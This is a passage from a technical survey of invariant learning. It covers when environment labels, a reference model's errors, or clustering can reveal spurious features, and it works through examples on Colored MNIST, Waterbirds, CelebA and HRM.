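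Even a feature whose mechanism does change can escape notice. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, include an example where a cause produces the label and the label produces an effect. The label has variance 1, half of it from the cause. The effect equals 0.5 times the label plus noise in one environment, and 2 times the label plus noise in the other. With noise of variance 1, the best linear prediction of the label from the effect has a coefficient of

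$$\frac{0.5}{0.5^2 + 1} = \frac{2}{2^2 + 1} = 0.4$$

in both environments. IRM with squared error has no reason to reject the effect, since the same rule is optimal in both. It doesn't even have a reason to prefer the cause, because the losses from each add up to 1. The effect's losses are 0.8 and 0.2, however, so risk extrapolation would penalise it, and ICP would notice that the errors differ in variance. A third environment with a strength of 1 would also expose it to IRM, because the coefficient there is 0.5.

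### Which sets of features pass?

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes exactly which sets pass when the environments vary enough. Write $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ for the direct causes of the label and $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ for its direct and indirect effects. If no environment changes how the label arises, and two further conditions hold, the sets with a stable relation to the label are

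$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{inv}} = \{S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S,\ S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\}$$

In words, a set passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes and no effect of the label. The two conditions are:

- **Parent activation:** every set that omits a direct cause has a relation to the label that changes between some pair of environments.
- **Descendant activation:** so does every set that contains an effect of the label.

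Colored MNIST violates parent activation, which is why the empty set passed. The violation also leaves the causal direction undetermined. If the label came first and then produced a matching shape 75% of the time, each environment would contain the same data as it does under the real process. The environment labels therefore show that colour is unstable, but not that shape causes the label. Changing the mix of digits would also settle the causal direction, because label 1 would become more common, which cannot happen if nothing in the data causes the label and the label's own mechanism is fixed.

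Parent activation can fail even when an environment changes every cause. If one cause has pushed the label to its maximum, changes in the others have no effect on it. Patel's condition assumes that such cases do not occur, and Patel acknowledges that data cannot confirm the condition.

When both conditions hold, the direct causes are the smallest set that passes, but usually not the only one. Once the direct causes are known, a feature that is not an effect of the label adds no information about the label, so including it does not harm stability. In Patel's simulations with eight features, between 92% and 100% of these larger sets passed. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, find the same ambiguity with features unrelated to the label, and add a selection step to find the smallest set. The ambiguity matters to someone looking for causes, but someone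 who only wants robust predictions could use any set that passes.

The argument so far assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, ICP's reliability depends on the test in its second step, and Patel found that two natural designs fail badly. He tried them on the true set of direct causes, where every rejection is a false positive, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.05. A test that compared examples with similar predicted labels had a rate of 0.493 for linear mechanisms. A test that estimated which environment each example came from rejected the true causes every time (a rate of 1.000). When environments differ strongly, their features take values in different ranges, which can lead a test to reject even when the features' relation to the label hasn't changed.

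Patel's preferred test groups examples with similar features and shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its false-positive rates were 0.067, 0.060 and 0.087 for three types of mechanism, much closer to the target. But it rejected only 28% of sets that combined the true causes with an effect of the label. Patel argues that this does not affect a search for the smallest set that passes, because the search reaches the true causes first. For someone who wants the most accurate predictor that passes, accepting a set that includes an effect is the more dangerous error.

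There is an awkward trade-off here. Large differences between environments make a stable relation more informative, but they also make stability harder to test.

### Diversity and the number of environments

How many environments does one need? Zhou and colleagues argue that their diversity matters more than their number. In the model they analyse, the label depends on $k$ stable dimensions of a $d$-dimensional input. Each of the other dimensions equals the label times a strength that varies by environment, plus noise. The number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

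$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how far the spurious features shift between them. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement for each one, so the total stays the same. Doubling $\gamma$ divides the total by four.

Their simulation results are consistent with this. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method found from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%.

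The group's results on real images are weaker evidence. For Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant removing the shared correlation between bird and background. IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%, but ERM's rose even more, from 68% to 84%, as expected once the misleading correlation is gone.

The number of environments still matters, because every combination of spurious features must vary in strength between them. Suppose two spurious features have strengths 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. Each feature changes a lot, but their sum has strength 4 in both environments. If the noise is the same everywhere, the sum looks stable. In a new environment where both strengths are −2, its relationship to the label would reverse.

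Zhou and colleagues' condition for identifying the stable part requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. It needs one independent difference between environments for each of the $d-k$ spurious dimensions, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments provide at most $|\mathcal{E}| - 1$. Ten spurious dimensions therefore require at least eleven environments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments may be enough when the spurious features vary in a more structured way.

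Other recent results need very few environments, but they assume more about the data. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that two environments in addition to a baseline can identify an entire causal graph, even with nonlinear mechanisms. They assume that:

- the graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes;
- one can recover the noise terms from the observed variables;
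- the variables are independent only where the graph implies it;
- every noise term changes its distribution between environments.

The last assumption concerns the label's own noise, which ICP requires to stay the same across environments. A dataset that meets one theorem's assumptions may therefore violate the other's.

Gu, Liao and Cai (2026), in *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS*, study inputs that combine hidden factors. Some factors affect the input the same way in every environment, while others affect it differently in each. Two environments are enough to separate the two kinds if those environments already show all the variation that matters. Gu et al. contrast this with IRM and related methods, whose guarantees need more environments as the number of hidden dimensions grows.

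### Where IRM fails

The original guarantee for IRM holds only for linear representations and sufficiently diverse environments. Two early critiques examined how IRM behaves outside those conditions, and even in simple linear problems.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a model in which the label generates both stable and spurious features. In the linear case, IRM can recover the best stable predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With fewer environments, some combination of spurious features, like the sum in the example above, may satisfy IRM's constraint in every training environment. A predictor that satisfies the constraint using only spurious features can even have a lower loss than the best stable predictor, in which case IRM selects it.

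A nonlinear network can also have an IRM penalty close to zero if it behaves like the stable predictor in the region where nearly all the training data lie, even if it behaves like the ERM model everywhere else. Such a network fails in much the same way as ERM on new data far enough from the training data, which are the data IRM was meant to handle.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) concerns the gap between the full IRM constraint and the simple multiplier in IRMv1. A small change to the earlier calculation makes the gap visible. Let shape match the label in 90% of cases instead of 75%, and leave the colour rates at 80% and 90%. Now consider the prediction

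$$f = 0.625 \times \text{shape} + 0.331 \times \text{colour}$$

Scaling $f$ up or down does not improve it in either environment, so its penalty is zero, apart from rounding. Its losses are 0.30 and 0.24, whereas the best rule based on shape alone has a loss of 0.36 in both. IRMv1 therefore prefers $f$, however large $\lambda$ is. If colour matches the label in only 10% of test cases, the loss of $f$ rises to 0.76, while that of the shape rule stays at 0.36. (The predicted labels would still be right 90% of the time, because shape has the larger weight. The damage is to the predicted values.)

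The full constraint would exclude $f$. The four possible values of $f$ reveal both shape and colour, so a flexible classifier could use them differently in each environment, which a single multiplier cannot do. Risk extrapolation would also penalise $f$, since its losses differ between the two environments.

Later work addressed some of these limitations. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* recasts the problem as a game between classifiers, one per environment, which avoids the nested optimisation. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* extends the approach beyond linear models, with added assumptions about how the hidden features depend on the label and the environment.

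*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a method, MRI, that changes IRM's condition. IRM requires the average label, given the prediction, to be the same in every environment, while MRI requires this of the average prediction, given the label. On one version of Colored MNIST, the test loss was 0.29 for MRI and 0.73 for ERM, compared with 0.24 for an ideal model. IRMv1 reached 0.47 with an improved optimiser. With the usual penalty its loss was 0.69, the same as always giving both labels a probability of 50%. It had apparently learned this constant prediction, which is useless but also satisfies the constraint.

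MRI's repair replaces one assumption about the environments with another. Its condition suits stable features that are effects of the label, but is less suited to causes, whose frequency given the label can change between environments. If 70% of the digits were above 4, the share of label-1 images that show such a digit would rise from 75% to 87.5%. MRI would penalise the use of shape for this change, even though shape predicts the label exactly as before.

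### Identifiable but hard to compute

Even when labelled environments determine which features are causal, finding those features may take too long. ICP tests every set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes or screening out weak predictors beforehand, but neither step solves the problem in general.

Gu, Fang and colleagues prove that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in the known methods. They ask whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments. Answering this is NP-hard, even though a single set is quick to check and the exact variances and covariances are given, so there is no sampling error. They translate 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a pair of environments in which each solution corresponds to a stable set. A method that solved every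 case in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but the conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still unproven.

The problem remains hard even when the environments vary enough to identify the stable predictor, and even when a reasonably accurate approximation would do. By contrast, finding the best linear predictor for the pooled data takes only routine algebra. These hardness results are for the worst case, and many real datasets may be much easier.

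Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, the "samplable supervised sparse recovery primitive". Roughly, they assume that in a certain kind of dataset, exhaustive search can find a predictive combination of a few features from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can. Their construction needs only two environments and adds one spurious feature whose strength varies between them. The stable combination is then identifiable, but an efficient method for finding it would contradict the assumption.

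This hardness result is conditional on an assumption motivated by, but not derived from, the planted clique conjecture, a better-known conjecture about finding hidden clusters in random networks. The difficulty also comes from finding the hidden combination at all, since the spurious feature is a single separate variable. The result of Gu, Fang and colleagues is better evidence of how hard it is to compare environments, because their problem becomes easy without the stability requirement.

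Approximate methods can still be useful. Wu and colleagues replace their exhaustive search with an approximation that handled gene data with 6,169 features. Gu, Fang and colleagues propose a regression that penalises each feature according to how much using it makes predictions vary between environments. With no penalty, this is ordinary regression, and under additional assumptions a large enough penalty gives the stable predictor.

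Intermediate penalties can be useful because complete stability can reduce accuracy. Suppose 95% of cows appear on grass in one environment and 70% in another, with camels on sand at the same rates. A stable predictor ignores the background, which prepares it for a place where every cow stands on sand but loses useful information wherever most cows still stand on grass. The right penalty depends on how far the new environment will differ from the old ones, which the training environments do not show.

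All these methods also need data labelled by environment. Liu and colleagues observe that modern datasets often merge several sources without keeping track of which data came from which. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for the labels, either in the data or in the behaviour of a model trained on it.

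## When can an ordinary model's mistakes reveal the spurious feature?

A model that classifies birds by their background will get most waterbirds on land wrong, so its errors help identify images where the background doesn't match the bird. Several methods train a reference model, usually by ERM, and use its errors or confidence in place of environment or group labels to train another model. They all assume that the reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature.

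The two-story table shows why this assumption matters. ERM follows colour there, so it errs on the 15% of examples whose colour does not match the label. In story A, colour is the spurious feature, and these examples are the most useful in the dataset because they show where it fails. In story B, colour causes the label, so the same examples are only noise.

### Training on the first model's failures

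In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) conclude that a correlated feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. They gave each of the ten digits its own colour in 99% of the training images and trained networks on two tasks. When the task was to name the digit, the link with colour cut accuracy on balanced test images from 96.4% to 50.3%. When the task was to name the colour, the link with the digit made almost no difference (100% and 99.97%). They call the first bias "malignant" and the second "benign".

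The malignant case was also visible during training. The loss on images with the usual colour fell quickly, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at the same time. The first is meant to be biased, and it uses a modified loss:

$$\ell_{\text{biased}} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct label, and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, this one multiplies each example's influence on training by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, the multiplier is three times as large when $p_y = 0.9$ as when $p_y = 0.1$. Training therefore keeps reinforcing whatever the network learned first.

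The second network uses the ordinary loss, but each example has a weight that compares the two networks' losses:

$$W = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.81. If the first network's probability is 0.99 instead, the weight is about 0.01. The second network thus learns mostly from examples that the first one does poorly on.

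When 99.5% of the training digits had their usual colour, this raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, accuracy on the images that break the correlation rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. The method needed the first network to be deliberately biased. When that network used the ordinary loss, accuracy on the digits with 99% usual colours was 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training, compared with 74.0% for the full method. An ordinary network also learns something about the digits, so its mistakes are a less reliable sign that it relied on colour.

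Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires someone to judge whether the bias in a dataset is of the kind that networks learn first. They describe this as a yes-or-no question that takes much less work to answer than labelling every image.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reduced the idea to two steps:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data, and list the training examples that it misclassifies (the error set).
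2. Train a second model by ERM, counting every example in the error set $\lambda$ times.

The two-story table shows how large $\lambda$ must be. If the first model follows colour, the error set consists of the examples whose colour does not match the label. In the reweighted data, colour then matches the label with a frequency of

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.15\,\lambda}$$

Shape still matches in 75% of cases, because its match rate is the same inside and outside the error set. Colour's match rate falls to 75% when $\lambda$ is about 1.9 and to 50% when it is about 5.7. When $\lambda$ is above 17, colour's rate is below 25%, and the best rule is to predict the opposite of what colour indicates. Between 1.9 and 17, the second model does best by following shape whenever the two features disagree, which is the desired result in story A but a very harmful one in story B.

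Liu and colleagues compared several methods on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the model judges how two sentences are related, and negation words are a misleading clue. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are a misleading clue. Liu and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group, as an upper reference point because it uses group labels for all the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

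| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. All the methods were tuned on a smaller validation set with group labels, and the gains largely disappear without it.

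On Waterbirds, the first model's error set (the examples it got wrong) included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set. The paper's figures imply that about half of the error set showed waterbirds on water, where the background points to the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model missed these because waterbirds are rare in the training data. These examples were still useful, because worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them.

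Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting label imbalance, which is a different problem from a misleading background. The same may be true of CivilComments, where just balancing the two labels did about as well as group DRO.

The first model also has to stop training at the right time. A network can eventually fit every image in Waterbirds, which would leave the error set empty. Stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked well, but stopping much earlier or later gave worse results.

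Updating the error set with the second model's own mistakes can also lower worst-group accuracy, which was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 88.6% with one every 50. Liu and colleagues leave the reason open, but one would expect this if mistakes are informative only when they come from a model that relies on the background.

### Turning mistakes into environments

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, uses the reference model to divide the training data into artificial environments. It has three steps:

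1. Train a reference model, for example by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjust these probabilities until IRM's gradient penalty for the reference model is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM, group DRO or a similar method.

The second step searches for the division of the data that makes the reference model look least stable. Creager and colleagues prove that if the model uses only a spurious feature, one such division splits the examples into two environments by whether that feature matches the label.

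Applied to the two-story table, the result depends entirely on which feature the reference model follows:

| Reference model follows | Environment | Share of data | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour matches | 85% | 75% | 100% |
| Colour | Colour does not match | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Shape | Shape matches | 75% | 100% | 85% |
| Shape | Shape does not match | 25% | 0% | 85% |

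If the reference model relies on colour, shape appears perfectly stable and colour appears useless. If it relies on shape, the reverse is true. ERM produces a model that relies on colour on these data, so EIIL should choose shape, whichever feature is causal.

These artificial environments also differ from each other much more than the real ones do. The rule that predicts 0.7 times the colour had gradients of 0.14 and −0.14 in the two original environments of Colored MNIST, but its gradients in the inferred ones are −0.42 and 2.38. This would explain why EIIL scored slightly higher on Colored MNIST (68.4%) than IRM did with the true environment labels (65.5%).

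A division that may depend on the label can make any feature look unstable. This happens to shape, the cause in story A, in the last two rows of the table. Lin and colleagues prove that if a method may divide the data freely, example by example, even the true causes can fail the invariance test. EIIL's search targets one fixed reference model, so the causes are safe only as long as that model does not use them.

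EIIL does well when its assumption holds. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7% with EIIL followed by group DRO, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Group DRO with the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. The ERM score is lower than in the comparison above, where Liu and colleagues also tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy. EIIL put most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in the same inferred environment. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

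In another experiment, Creager and colleagues altered census data so that the correlation between income and membership of certain groups, defined by race and sex, was reversed between the training and test data. On the test data, ERM's accuracy was 31.1% and EIIL's was 78.8%.

As with Just Train Twice, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one on Waterbirds. Creager and colleagues suspect that ERM relies mainly on easy features, such as background colour, early in training.

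### A dataset with the roles reversed

In all these tests, the researchers knew which feature was spurious and that ordinary training would rely on it. Lin and colleagues therefore built MCOLOR, which follows story B by swapping the roles of colour and shape in Colored MNIST. Shape is now the spurious feature, and it matches the label in only 10% of test cases.

The first two columns of results below are test accuracies from their experiment, and the other two come from a calculation. If a model follows shape and colour whenever they agree, and follows shape with probability $r$ when they disagree, its expected accuracy is $0.10 + 0.65\,r$ on Colored MNIST and $0.85 - 0.75\,r$ on MCOLOR. Solving for $r$ shows which feature each model was using.

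| Method | Accuracy, Colored MNIST | Accuracy, MCOLOR | $r$, Colored MNIST | $r$, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Each of the three methods without environment labels learned almost the same rule from both datasets, as the impossibility theorem predicts. EIIL discarded colour both times and Learning from Failure mostly kept it, so each did badly on one dataset. Only IRM, which received the environment labels, learned a rule suited to each dataset.

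The result for Learning from Failure is a little surprising, since the method is designed to reduce a model's reliance on features like colour. Its weights were apparently too mild or too noisy to do so here. The method's original digit experiments had no flipped labels, whereas a quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST contradict the digit.

### Which feature predicts better in training?

ERM follows colour in the two-story table because colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%. Creager and colleagues tested what happens when this order changes by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, normally 25%, while keeping the link between colour and the final label the same. Shape becomes the better predictor once the share falls below 15%.

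With more than 20% of the labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM given the true environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. At these noise levels the reference model had learned shape, so the inferred environments made shape look unstable and colour look reliable.

Creager and colleagues confirmed the explanation by replacing the ERM model with a hand-written rule that uses only colour. With this rule as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL's failures with the ERM model therefore came from the feature that model relied on. The transition is gradual, presumably because networks trained near the 15% mark use both features.

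An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows the same pattern in artificial data that change over time. A causal feature predicts the right label in 90% or 80% of cases throughout. A spurious feature, apart from some measurement noise, is right in 99.9% of cases in the first half of the period and in 70%, 80% or 90% in the second half, averaging about 85%, 90% or 95% overall. The researchers tested every model under four conditions, with the spurious feature right in 99.9%, 80%, 20% or 10% of cases. The table shows each model's accuracy in the worst of the four.

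| Causal feature right | Spurious feature right, on average | ERM | EIIL | HRM | ZIN | IRM with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 50.0% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
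| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), which clusters the data, did no better than guessing, while Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, had access to the time of each example.

EIIL's advantage over ERM grows as the spurious feature becomes a better predictor relative to the causal one. When the causal feature was the better predictor by 5 points, EIIL's worst accuracy was 40 points below ERM's. When the two features were equally good, it was 5 points above. EIIL's lead was between 23 and 30 points when the spurious feature was 5 points better, 41 when it was 10 points better, and 52 when it was 15 points better. EIIL still did poorly when the features were equally good, since its average accuracy over the four conditions was 50.8%, compared with 68.7% for ERM.

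So a model's mistakes best reveal the spurious feature when the model relies on it most heavily. This helps people who already know that ERM is failing, but the training data alone cannot show whether it is.

What a reference model learns depends on more than how well each feature predicts the label. In the digit-naming task of Nam and colleagues, the digit completely determined the label and colour matched it in only 99% of cases, yet the network relied heavily on colour. Similarly, the background in Waterbirds matches the label 95% of the time, while the bird always does. In such cases the assumption holds because networks learn some features more readily than others.

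Results on less artificial data are mixed. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data and tested them on data from Africa, which they had left out of training. EIIL scored 64.8% and Learning from Failure 61.7%, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues conjecture that the reference model had learned the spurious features in this task, which EIIL requires.

On a version of CelebA in which gender was a misleading clue for detecting smiles, the worst test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM, 50.5% for EIIL and 44.4% for Learning from Failure. IRM, which received environments built from the gender labels, reached 75.0%. In a test of predicting the prices of newer houses from those of older ones, EIIL's worst test error was about twice that of ERM (1.39 against 0.67).

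### Several spurious features at once

The examples so far have each had one spurious feature, and a reference model that relies on that feature makes mistakes exactly where the feature fails to predict the label. Chen and colleagues, in their study of invariant learning with inferred groups, show that this no longer holds when there are two spurious features.

Suppose every image has a colour that matches the label 90% of the time, a small patch that matches 80% of the time, and a digit shape that matches 75% of the time. The two labels are equally common, and given the label, the three features are independent. A reference model that uses only colour and patch will follow colour whenever the two disagree. Its mistakes are therefore the images with the wrong colour, and splitting the data by those mistakes shows that colour is unstable. But the patch matches the label 80% of the time in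 both groups. It looks as stable as shape and predicts better, so an invariant learner will use it. If the patch later matches the label only 10% of the time, a model that follows it will be wrong 90% of the time.

From this kind of case Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that inferred groups must meet:

- **Falsity exposure:** if something computed from the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, it must carry no information about the label at all.
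- **Label balance:** each label must have the same share in every group.

In symbols, the first condition says that for any function $h$ of the spurious features $X_s$, and all groups $g$ and $g'$,

$$P(Y \mid h(X_s), g) = P(Y \mid h(X_s), g') \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(Y \mid h(X_s)) = P(Y)$$

The patch violates it. Its relation to the label is the same in both groups, and it is informative.

The second condition matters because a stable feature can seem unstable when the mix of labels differs between groups. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to MultiNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Suppose a feature indicates the correct label in 75% of cases in both groups, whichever label is correct. By Bayes' rule, when it indicates the first label, it is right about 90% of the time in the first group and 34% in the second. An invariant learner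 would penalise the feature for this difference, even though the difference comes only from the label ratios.

Colored MNIST meets both conditions because it is symmetric. Its labels are equally common, and red predicts one label as reliably as green predicts the other. Good results on it are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on datasets where the spurious features are less regular.

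To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues built Patched-Colored MNIST, which has two independent spurious features like those in the example. They supplied the methods with the true spurious features, so errors by a reference model could not affect the results. Splitting the data into majority and minority groups and applying IRM gave a test accuracy of 63.9%, even with settings chosen on data from the test distribution. An alternative grouping that satisfies both conditions gave 70.2%, and the maximum is about 75%.

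The alternative grouping comes from the paper's own method, SCILL, which uses the probability that the reference model assigns to a label as well as the model's errors. It sorts examples by this probability and keeps splitting them until the model's output no longer predicts the label within a group. In the example above, an image with the right colour and the wrong patch gets a less confident prediction than one where both are right, so the two can go into different groups. SCILL then reweights the examples so that each label has the same share in every group.

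With an ERM reference model on Patched-Colored MNIST, SCILL with IRM reached 67.5%, compared with 63.6% for EIIL. On sentence pairs where shared words no longer predict the answer, it reached 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. Both conditions seem to matter, since adding label weights to EIIL did not help on the sentence pairs, and SCILL lost most of its advantage without them.

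SCILL's guarantee still requires a reference model that uses only spurious features and predicts as well as those features allow. For the sentence pairs, Chen and colleagues used a model built on hand-crafted features of the sentences' syntax, and writing down such features requires already knowing a good deal about what is spurious.

### What later methods still assume

More recent methods need fewer labels and less computation, and they score considerably higher. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) retrain only the last layer of a trained ERM network, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. They retrain it on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class, and choose the settings with EIIL's inferred environments, so they need no group labels. Worst-group accuracy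 rose from 66.4% to 88.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.4% to 85.3% on CelebA.

Ghaznavi and colleagues say their method is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it aims only to make a trained model robust against the shortcuts it has learned, not to identify spurious features. This narrower goal is the right one only if the model has in fact learned a shortcut. In story B, the model has learned the cause of the label, and training it equally on its successes and its failures would weaken its reliance on that cause.

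The method also works only when the reference model's losses separate the groups. In datasets with a strong spurious correlation, the share of minority examples differed between EIIL's two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. The difference was only 0.8 points for the rarer label in CivilComments, and between 1 and 2 points for two of the MultiNLI labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore restrict the label-free version to datasets with spurious correlations, so a user must first recognise that a dataset has one.

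Unlike hand-made labels, the loss reflects every shortcut the model relies on. Ghaznavi and colleagues created images with two spurious features and supplied labels for only one. When the unlabelled feature matched the class in 95% of cases, a competing method that used those labels to balance the groups scored about 35 points lower than a version given labels for both features. The loss-based method was less affected, and tuning without group labels worked better than tuning with the incomplete ones. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a model's confidence contains information that its errors alone do not.

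Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, also estimate the first model's uncertainty. In the second stage, examples that the model classified correctly have a weight of 1, and the weight of each misclassified example depends on how uncertain the model was about it. The method still treats the first model's errors as the sign of a spurious correlation.

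The same holds for *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which also retrains only the last layer. It picks the validation examples with the highest loss in each class, then adjusts the internal features of a small set of training examples until a last layer trained on them does well on those hard cases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 30.6% to 89.2% on CelebA. These are among the best results for methods that do not train on group labels, though Yazdan Parast and colleagues still used such labels to choose between models.

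Some of this success may come from the balance of the validation data. Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds validation set splits both landbirds and waterbirds evenly between land and water backgrounds (467 landbirds appear on land and 466 on water). The background therefore carries no information about the label in the validation set, and a high loss is a much better sign of a misleading background than it would be in the training data. CelebA's validation set is not balanced this way (only 182 of its 3,056 blond people are men), so balance cannot be the whole explanation.

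This dependence is clearest in MetaShift, a collection of cat and dog photographs. The training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, whereas the validation and test images all show an animal with a shelf. HSFM raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 64.1% to 77.2%, using hard examples that came from these new conditions.

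## When can clustering the data reveal the spurious feature?

Some methods divide the pooled data into clusters, rather than looking for examples that a model gets wrong, and use the clusters in place of recorded environments. Suppose a collection mixes photographs of cows on grass at farms and cows on sand at zoos. If clustering separated the two sources, comparing them would show that the animal's shape is a reliable feature, unlike the background.

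Clustering the data can reveal the spurious features only if their relation to the label differs more between clusters than that of the causal features. Lin and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) and warn that it may not hold.

### Heterogeneous risk minimisation

Liu and colleagues' HRM groups examples by how their features relate to the label, not by how similar the features are. Each cluster has its own predictor, and an example usually joins the cluster whose predictor comes closest to its label. If one cluster's predictor is $y = x$ and another's is $y = -x$, an example with $x = 2$ and $y = 1.9$ almost certainly belongs to the first.

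The method repeats three steps:

1. Fit a mixture of predictors to the pooled data, using all the features in the first round.
2. Treat the clusters as environments and train a model that selects features, with a penalty on features whose best weights differ between clusters.
3. Take the features that the model did not select, and cluster the data again using only those.

The first step chooses the predictors $f_j$ and the cluster shares $q_j$ to maximise

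$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, \mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\, f_j(\psi_i),\, \sigma^2\big)$$

where $\psi_i$ stands for the features in use, $K$ is the number of clusters, and the normal density $\mathcal{N}$ allows for a fixed amount of noise around each prediction.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a "circular dependency" in this procedure, because dividing the data well requires knowing the spurious features, which can't be found without a good division. They expect the two steps to improve each other over several rounds, and they prove that either step can reach the right answer if the other already has it. This does not show that the procedure reaches the right answers when it starts with neither, and they have no proof that the clustering step converges.

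The loop worked well in their two simulations. In the first, 95% of the training data came from an environment where a spurious variable closely followed the label, and 5% came from an environment where the relation was weakly reversed. The test environments included strong reversals. In the second, the spurious variable was a noisy effect of the label, and the noise was much larger in the test environments. The table gives each method's error in its worst test environment.

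| Method | Spurious link from selection | Spurious effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.608 | 0.689 |
| EIIL | 0.613 | 1.884 |
| HRM, one round | 0.577 | 1.430 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.465 | 0.321 |
| IRM with true environments | 0.472 | 0.392 |

A single round of clustering helped only slightly in the first simulation and did much worse than ERM in the second, so the gains came from re-clustering. Both simulations suited the method because the causal relation stayed fixed, the spurious one changed sharply, and each feature was a separate variable.

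HRM also had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments across three tasks with real data on car insurance purchases, incomes and house prices. In the insurance task, the researchers had selected the data so that sex correlated with buying insurance in training and the correlation reversed in the test. However, HRM's accuracy was near chance in the time-shift experiment of Lin and colleagues.

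### Clustering the two-story table

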